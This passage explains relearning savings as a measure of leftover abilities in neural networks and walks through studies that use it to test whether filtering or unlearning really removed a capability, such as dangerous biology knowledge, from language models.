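When Ebbinghaus had read a series only 8 or 16 times, he did not recognise it the next day, but he still learned it faster than a new one. He needed about 31 readings to recite such a series for the first time, so he had never known these by heart. Savings can therefore come from material that a learner met but never mastered. A model that had half learned Latin in pretraining, without passing a Latin test, might also learn it quickly later, even though its Latin would count as missing rather than lost under the definition used here.

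For a neural network, the comparison is with a never-trained control. If *N* is the number of training steps needed to reach a chosen score,

savings = (*N* of the control − *N* of the model under study) / *N* of the control.

Suppose a control needs 1,000 steps to reach 70% on a Latin test and the model under study needs 850, a savings of 15%. But the model may have read a lot of Italian, which would help it learn Latin. If a control that has read the same Italian needs 900 steps, the savings compared with that control are only 50/900, or about 6%.

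Savings of 15% do not mean that 15% of the ability is left. Murre and Chessa prove that the two figures match if memory strength grows by the same amount with every unit of learning. Let that amount be *ν*, so that the first learning builds a strength of *νL*. If a fraction *f* remains, relearning has to supply the rest:

*νL*ₜ = *νL* − *fνL*, so (*L* − *L*ₜ) / *L* = *f*.

A network's score usually rises quickly in some parts of training and slowly in others, so this assumption rarely holds. Savings can show that something remains, but not how much.

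Savings also depend on the score chosen as the goal. Measurements in people are unreliable when the goal is one perfect recitation, because a single slip can add another round of learning. Murre and Chessa mention fixing this with a lower goal, such as 50% or 80% correct.

### A speech model that lost its German

People adopted from abroad as young children often have no conscious memory of their first language, yet some relearn its sounds unusually fast. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same thing happens in speech recognition models, whose ability to learn does not change with age. The models had 109 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 hours of recorded speech in each language.

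The researchers compared three groups:

- German-first models trained on German for 8,400 steps and then on French.
- English-first models trained on English for the same number of steps and then on French.
- French-only models never trained on another language.

Before the switch to French, the German-first models transcribed German with 13.8% of the words wrong. Within 4,000 steps of French training, their accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript fell to 25.9%. They scored 25.4% on the same test when the recordings were shuffled, so they were getting almost nothing from the German audio. Their French eventually became about as good as the French-only models', at 93.6% compared with 93.7%.

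The speech model in the German test has an encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which writes the text. The researchers used an unusual design, joining the changing encoder to the decoder saved from the German training. The low score therefore shows only that the old decoder could no longer use the encoder's output.

The researchers then trained all three groups on German and counted the steps each needed to reach 70% accuracy. The German-first models needed 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%) and 12.8% fewer than the English-first models (10.9% to 14.8%).

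The comparison with the French-only models cannot show by itself that early German caused the savings. The German-first models had also learned two languages and switched between them, and either experience might make a model quicker to learn another language. The English-first models had the same kind of history. English is also related to German and shares many of its sounds, so these models should have had much of the benefit of knowing a similar language.

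The two results together show that learning English first helped little. If the French-only models needed 1,000 steps, the German-first models needed 857 and the English-first models needed 857/0.872, or about 983. English therefore saved less than 2%, so nearly all of the 14.3% saving depended on having learned German. A language closer to German, such as Dutch, might have saved more than English did.

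Relearning speed separated the German-first models from the English-first ones much better than the models' internal states did. Plantinga and colleagues measured how similarly different models represented 500 German recordings. The German-first models were closer to German-only models than French-only models were, by 8.3% on the study's scale. But the English-first models were closer too, by 6.3%, and the two confidence intervals overlapped widely.

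The remaining traces of German were mostly in the encoder's first four layers, which process basic features of sound. When the researchers swapped layers between German-first and French-only models, swapping these early layers left the smallest difference in relearning speed. According to the abstract, the German-first models' advantage disappeared, but according to the introduction, the swap removed a significant fraction of it. Either way, the models seem to have kept some useful processing of German sounds, which is much less than the ability to transcribe German.

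### Facts taught, matched or taught wrongly

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied the idea to single facts. When a model learns that a person or thing has a certain property, it also becomes familiar with the name, the possible answers and the form of the question, all of which could speed up later learning.

Zhou's experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open base model, and 576 invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". He had already screened out any fact whose answer the model ranked first. He used 384 facts to settle the procedure and kept 192 for the final test. Each fact had one of three histories.

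| History | What the model read, for example |
|---|---|
| Taught | Myrorak's element is zoridium, and Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Matched | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha, and Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Taught wrongly | Myrorak's element is queltrium, and Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

In the matched history, the model saw the name and the answer but never the link between them. Zhou trained several copies of the model, teaching each fact in one copy and matching it in another, so easy facts could not give one history an advantage.

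Zhou then trained all the copies on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without any of the old ones. After 100 steps, he retrained a separate copy on each fact, using two sentences that stated it correctly. He tested each copy with differently worded questions after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates.

Each kind of fact had eight possible answers. If *p* is the correct answer's share of the probability that the model gave to those eight, its log-odds are

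ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Zhou calculated how much the log-odds rose from the start of retraining, averaged the rise over the five tests, and subtracted the matched history's average from the taught history's. The difference averaged 0.177 nats (natural-log units). A gain of that size multiplies the odds by about 1.19, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 54%. The difference was positive in all three repetitions with different random seeds, and each 95% interval excluded zero.

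This first experiment had only the taught and matched histories. A repeat with all three gave the following results.

| Comparison | Average difference in gain | Seeds with an interval above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Taught against matched | 0.170 nats | 2 of 3 |
| Taught wrongly against matched | −0.002 nats | 0 of 3 |
| Taught against taught wrongly | 0.171 nats | 3 of 3 |

The wrongly taught facts test whether the model relearns faster just because it has practised the question. The model had learned a wrong answer to a question about Myrorak's element, but this gave it no measurable advantage in learning the right one. Zhou points out that the wrong answer may also have interfered with learning the right one, cancelling out a small benefit from practice.

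Zhou also converted the advantage into training steps. The model needed a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to raise the correct answer to 90% when it learned new facts. Taught facts reached that level about 0.69 updates sooner than matched ones, or about 18% of the updates needed for a new fact. The percentage is less certain than the 0.177 nats because the new facts were a separate set. With one of the three seeds, the interval for the difference in updates included zero.

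The model had only partly forgotten the taught facts when retraining began. Their log-odds were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats higher than those of the matched facts, so the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high. The 0.177-nat advantage excludes this head start because it counts only the rise during retraining. It also stayed positive when Zhou adjusted for the head start statistically.

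The 18% includes the head start because it is based on the number of steps to a fixed level. For a fact that starts at chance among eight answers, the log-odds of the correct answer must rise by about 4.1 nats to reach 90%. If they rose steadily, a head start of 0.4 nats would by itself save about a tenth of the steps. More than half of the 18% could therefore come from knowledge that an ordinary test would still have detected.

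Zhou tried to make the model forget more completely. One method reduced the head start to about 0.09 nats, but it damaged the model so badly that it could hardly predict text. The experiment therefore shows that partly forgotten facts are quicker to relearn, but not whether the same is true of facts that a model no longer shows any sign of knowing.

### Story models that never saw a twist

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested an ability that their models sometimes almost completely stopped showing. They pretrained models with 91 million parameters on children's stories, each with a list of its features, such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist. The models learned to write stories with the features listed in a prompt.

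The researchers then used three methods to train the models to stop writing twists. All three removed the stories with twists from the training data, and the first made no other change. The second put the label "twist" on stories with foreshadowing instead. The third added the label to stories without twists, which taught the model to ignore requests for a twist.

Afterward, the researchers retrained the models only on stories with twists. They did the same with a control model that had never seen such stories in pretraining. They then measured what share of the new stories contained a twist, using a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to recognise twists with 92% accuracy. The table has two rows for each method because they used two learning rates.

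| How the model had learned to drop twists | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "twist" labels | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| False "twist" labels | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| "Twist" in place of "foreshadowing" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| "Twist" in place of "foreshadowing" | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Twist stories removed only | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
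| Twist stories removed only | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Control that had never seen twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models trained with false labels give the fairest comparison because they started at 12%, the same as the control. After 30 steps they reached 56% and 44%, while the control reached 31%. A test before retraining would have found no difference between a model that had once written twists and one that had never seen any.

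The other four models started between 31% and 69%, so they had not fully stopped writing twists. Their higher scores after 30 steps are partly due to these higher starting scores. The model that began at 69% was already writing twists in most of its stories, so its rise to 88% is weak evidence of how fast it could relearn a lost ability.

Even the fairest comparison is uncertain. Jain and colleagues call these scores noisy, and one model's score fell from 88% to 50%, then rose to 75%. They don't report how many stories each score is based on, but nearly all the scores are multiples of one sixteenth. If each is based on 16 stories, the results after 30 steps are nine and seven stories with twists, against five for the control. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as nine to five, in the same direction, about one time in seven, and one at least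 as large as seven to five more than one time in three.

The models' prediction error, or loss, gives stronger support. On stories with twists, the retrained models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Loss is averaged over every token, so a few unusual stories matter much less. But the control was not perfectly matched, because the retrained models had gone through an extra round of training on stories without twists, which may have improved their storytelling in general.

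In a simpler experiment from the same paper, small models learned to count how often a letter appeared in a string. The researchers took models that could count the letter *a*, trained them to count *b* instead, and then retrained them to count *a*. Most regained perfect accuracy within 1,000 steps, though models that had seen very little counting of *b* in pretraining took about 3,000. A control that had learned to count *b* but never *a* needed 4,500 steps, and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates. Already knowing how to count *b* evidently didn't make learning to count *a* as fast as relearning it.

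An evaluator who tests only at the end of retraining can miss the savings, because the control may have caught up by then. In the story experiment, the control had caught up by 3,000 steps, at 81%. Zhou's taught facts were furthest ahead after about two updates, and their lead had almost disappeared after 16.

### Setting up a comparison

The retraining examples, test items and learning rates need the same care as in any test that uses brief training. An evaluator who wants to use relearning speed should also settle the following before starting:

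- the controls, including one that has learned something closely related to the ability
- the target score, which should be above every model's starting score and below perfection
- the steps at which to test, with most of them early in retraining.

If the model under study starts ahead of the control, the evaluator should report that difference separately, because it is not evidence of faster learning.

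The hardest part of this comparison is getting a suitable control model. It should have the same size, design and training as the model under study, except that its training left out whatever teaches the ability. For a large model, that may mean paying for a second full training run. A developer may already have a suitable control if it filtered the subject out of another model's training data for research. An unrelated public model is a poor substitute because it may learn faster or slower for reasons that have nothing to do with the ability.

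To test for facts, an evaluator can use new material as the baseline, as Ebbinghaus did, instead of a new model. The evaluator compares how fast the model learns the facts in question with how fast it learns similar facts it cannot have seen, such as invented ones or events from after its training. If the two sets are equally hard and the model learns the facts in question faster, it has probably seen them before. This rarely works for skills, because it is hard to find a new skill of equal difficulty. For example, no obvious new language is exactly as hard for a given model as German.

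A single released model also gives much less certainty than an experiment that trains several. Suppose an evaluator has five controls whose relearning times typically differ from their average by 8% (the standard deviation), and the model under study is 14% faster than that average. The standard error of the difference is

8% × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 8.8%,

so a lead of 14% is only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. Retraining the same model several times reduces the noise from retraining, but not the variation between models with different original training runs. Plantinga and colleagues could detect savings of about 14% because they trained several models of each kind. Zhou's 0.177 nats are likewise an average over 192 facts, and cannot show whether the model once knew a particular one.

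Finding no savings doesn't prove that an ability was missing all along. Luo and colleagues used an artificial language whose rules form a hierarchy, and savings shrank as the model trained longer without the dropped rules. After long training, only the rules at the top of the hierarchy still showed savings, and the model relearned those at the three lowest levels more slowly than a new network learned them. At the lowest level it was slower from the start, because a new network learned those rules in very few steps, while the trained model first had to lose its tendency to avoid them.

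## Checking a claim that an ability was removed on purpose

A developer that says a model lacks some dangerous ability may have left the relevant material out of pretraining, or may have let the model learn it and then trained the ability away, which researchers call machine unlearning. Both methods can produce the same low score, as in the earlier example of knowledge about weapons.

Checking the claim therefore takes three models: the original, the treated model and a never-trained control. The table shows invented results on a test with four options per question.

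| Model | Score | Score after the same brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 82% |
| Treated | 25% | 74% |
| Never-trained control | 25% | 32% |

The original model scored 80%, so it had an ability to remove. The control gained seven points from retraining, which is roughly what retraining teaches a model that starts without the ability. The treated model gained 49 points, so it must have kept most of what it needed.

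### Same outputs, different history

In this example, the treated model behaves differently from the control only after retraining. A developer might hope to prevent this by training the treated model to match the control's behavior exactly before retraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether an exact match would be enough to keep the difference from appearing.

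Researchers pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, which is zero only if they are identical, fell almost to zero. The researchers also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the control in the same way. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps.

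| Model | Learned Korean earlier | Speed of learning Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | slow |
| Bilingual model trained to copy the control | yes | fast |
| New network trained to copy the control | no | about as slow as the control |

The same thing happened with arithmetic. A model learned all four operations, then learned to copy a control that knew only addition and subtraction. It relearned multiplication and division much faster than the control or a new network learned them. The three ranked in the same order at every learning rate.

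Models with different weights can produce the same outputs but learn at different speeds when trained further. For example, a tiny network might output the product of two weights, *a* and *b*, when the right output is 5. If one model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 5, and another has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.1, both output 0. Training changes *a* in proportion to the error and to *b*. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first step raises *a* by 0.01 × 5 × 5 = 0.25 in the first model and by 0.01 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.005 in the second, so their outputs become 1.25 and 0.0005. The first model is already a quarter of the way to the right output because it still had a useful weight, which no test of its outputs could have detected before this training.

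The German experiment included English-first models, but the Korean one had no equivalent, so some of the bilingual model's speed may come from having read twice as much text or having learned any second language. The arithmetic experiment is better in this respect, because the control got extra English text in place of the missing problems and trained for the same number of steps.

Lee and colleagues also trained new networks to copy the outputs of models treated by three common unlearning methods, rather than those of the control. These networks relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than the treated models, and in some cases almost as slowly as the control. Adding random noise to a treated model's weights before the copying gave results in between, and more noise made relearning slower. It helps to ask a developer whether it adjusted the old weights or trained new ones, because a low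 score is stronger evidence that the ability is gone if the weights are new.

### Filtered and treated models compared

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two routes in much larger models. The researchers pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including a final stage of mid-training. One model got the unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed documents related to dangerous biology. The stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The researchers also treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal states produced by unwanted material.

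To measure what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option biology questions that serves as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right, so some answers can be guessed without knowing the biology. To find the guessable questions, the researchers showed three other language models only the answer options. All three models picked the right answer for 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected if they had each guessed independently at random. The researchers dropped those 405 questions and kept the other 868.

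| Model | All questions | Dropped questions | Kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Without the correction, a filtered model that scores 41% seems to know a fair amount of the biology, even though much of that score comes from shortcuts. But the correction may also discard some real evidence. The unfiltered model led by 16.5 points on the dropped questions and 9.3 on the kept ones, so biological knowledge probably helped with the dropped questions too. Someone who knows the subject can sometimes spot the only true statement among four without seeing the question.

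On the kept questions, the filtered model scored nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers scored the likelihood of each full answer without showing the options together, the filtered models did about as well as chance. That suggests the nine points come mostly from leftover shortcuts in the questions. The researchers also checked that the filtered model wasn't just unfamiliar with the question format. Practice on about 99,000 other multiple-choice items raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by only about two points each.

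Retraining distinguished filtering from circuit breaking much more clearly than the first scores had. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as earlier treatments had withstood. Retraining on unrelated text, which can't teach a model virology, was even more informative. It quickly undid the circuit breaking, so the treated model must still have had the knowledge, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

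Filtering did not stop models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models lacked the facts but did well when given the passage, whereas circuit breaking also made it harder for models to use the passage. A developer that claims to have removed an ability should therefore say whether it means stored knowledge or the whole task, because a filtered model that fails a test of stored knowledge may still do the task with a search engine.

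The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. When they tested another group's models, filtering out toxic material did not consistently make the models harder to retrain.

### How much the filter missed

The advantage of filtering over unlearning depends heavily on the filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as the unwanted subject. For some models, they removed documents that a classifier had marked as medical. For others, they blanked out individual medical words and phrases. They compared both kinds of filtering with representation misdirection (RMU), an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal states for unwanted material in a random direction.

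They then retrained the largest models on medical text until each predicted it as well as an unfiltered model did. The model trained on data with words blanked out needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, but the one trained on data with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. Removing documents leaves medical sentences in articles on other subjects, and a model can learn from them. The paper cites GPT-2, which picked up some French from short phrases in English web pages.

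Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that later training on the left-out data restored nearly all the lost performance. This is a much smaller advantage for document filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found, although the studies differ in subject, treatment and measure. The later training could have taught the models the ability for the first time, so evidence that a model never learned an ability doesn't show that the ability is hard to teach.

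### When the control is contaminated

If the control model has learned some of the unwanted material, the treatment looks more effective than it is, because the treated model can keep some of the ability and still score about the same as the control. This can easily happen when the control was "retrained without the data" from a checkpoint already trained on similar data.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) came across the problem in *Suppression or Deletion* while testing 12 unlearning methods on image models. The models had first learned general image recognition from ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled pictures, and then learned to sort pictures into ten classes. Each method had to make the model forget one class, such as birds. One of the methods was retraining, which is usually the standard for judging the others, but here it started from the ImageNet-21K checkpoint and left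 out that class only in the second stage.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal states into many features, to find the features that respond to birds. They inserted the original model's values for these features into each treated model and counted how many bird pictures it then recognised.

| Method | Before | Insertion at layer 8 | At layer 9 | At layer 10 |
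|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the checkpoint | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn, which changes selected weights | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| EU-K, which resets some layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most methods gave high figures, as the first three did. Jang and colleagues conclude that these methods hide a class without deleting it. They attribute the retraining result to features left over from ImageNet-21K.

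The test is less direct than it sounds, because the inserted values come from the original model and the researchers amplified them. If *o* is a feature's value in the original model and *t* its value in the treated one, the new value is

*t* + 10(*o* − *t*).

Suppose *o* is 1. If the treated model has fully kept the feature, *t* is 1 and the test changes nothing. If the model has completely lost the feature, *t* is 0 and the new value is 10. The more of a feature the treatment removes, the more strongly the test puts it back. A high score therefore shows that the later layers respond to bird features, but the treated model may no longer be able to find those features in a picture.

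The figures for retraining are also surprisingly high. That model had never learned in its second stage which of its ten answers means "bird", so a strong push may simply have made the other nine answers less likely. Pushes of the same size along unrelated features would help test this. EU-K's zeros are also ambiguous, because freshly trained later layers might be unable to use the inserted features, whatever the earlier layers still contain. Jang and colleagues advise caution because sparse autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights.

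Despite these doubts, the warning about the control still applies. A model that skipped the second stage of training can serve as a control for that stage, but not as one that was never trained on birds, because it had already learned about them from ImageNet-21K.

A control model may also look contaminated when it is clean. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), Gao, Unal and colleagues retrained image models from scratch without one class. The new models never gave that class as an answer, but a linear probe could still pick it out from their internal states.

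| Model | Probe accuracy, one of 10 classes | Probe accuracy, one of 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained from scratch without the class | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Treated by training on random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% |

In the test with 100 classes, the treated model scored 79%, but this does not show a hidden ability because the clean control scored higher. In the test with ten classes, the treated model scored 15 points above the control, and only this difference could count as evidence that it kept some of the ability.

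Language models can produce the same false alarm. On TOFU, an unlearning test with questions about invented authors, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model never trained on the target facts still answered a considerable share of the questions correctly. This is probably because the facts it did learn resembled the ones left out.

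An evaluator can tell a guessable test from a contaminated control by writing new questions of the same kind about people or things that appear in no model's training data. If the control gets 30% of the target questions right and 29% of the new ones, the questions are guessable. If it gets 30% of the target questions right but only 5% of the new ones, some of the target material probably got into its training data, and the evaluator should search the data for it.

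### When the treated model falls below the control

A treated model can also be slower to relearn than the control. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of pretraining and, at regular intervals, trained the model to predict some of those documents worse. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Filtered only | Filtered and suppressed | Ratio |
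|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The suppressed models had been exposed to much more medical text than the filtered models but learned medicine far more slowly. Their savings are therefore negative under the formula for relearning savings. Glarou and Jaggi did not examine whether the suppressed models had kept any medical knowledge internally, so the slower learning could mean that these models had less medical knowledge or that they had become harder to train.

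Output probabilities can reveal this kind of overshooting without retraining. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small language models the birthplaces of invented people, then made them forget 48 of those birthplaces. For comparison, he trained models that never learned the 48 facts. He also built models in which the facts were certain to be hidden, by freezing the lower layers during unlearning so that anything stored there remained.

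Answer probabilities distinguished the hidden facts from the never-learned ones, which tests of the answers could hardly do. A GPT-2 model that had never learned a person's birthplace gave the right city an average log-probability of −9 nats, or about 1 in 8,000. After negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from its old answers, the figure was −33 or −36 nats depending on the run (−33 nats is about 1 in 200 trillion). Never having learned the birthplace would not explain such a low probability for the right city. Part of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probability of the right answers for people that no model had learned about, but the drop was larger for the people the model had been trained to forget.

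Kaleem expressed each comparison as the chance that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in the treated model than in the never-taught one, so 0.5 means no difference. The table gives his results for Qwen3-0.6B, but the relearning range for hidden facts covers both models.

| Test | Facts known to be hidden | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
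| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Kaleem concludes that for both RMU and NPO, probes find nothing while relearning finds a good deal. With 48 facts on each side, however, chance alone typically moves these figures by about 0.06. The difference is clear for RMU, where an evaluator who used only a probe would have concluded that the facts had been removed. But the two NPO results are close to each other and to 0.5.

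The bilingual model that Lee and colleagues trained would have passed the probability check, because it had learned to copy the control's probabilities. Only relearning exposed it. In the suppressed medical models, relearning was the misleading test, so an evaluator should use both tests and treat a result well below the control's as a sign of suppression.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders seldom have all three models. By 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result. A developer that can't afford a full-sized control could use the same data and filter to train a small filtered model and a small unfiltered one, and publish both, as O'Brien and colleagues did with theirs. But results from a small pair may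 not hold for a large model. The delay that Glarou and Jaggi measured grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in their largest, which had only about a billion parameters.
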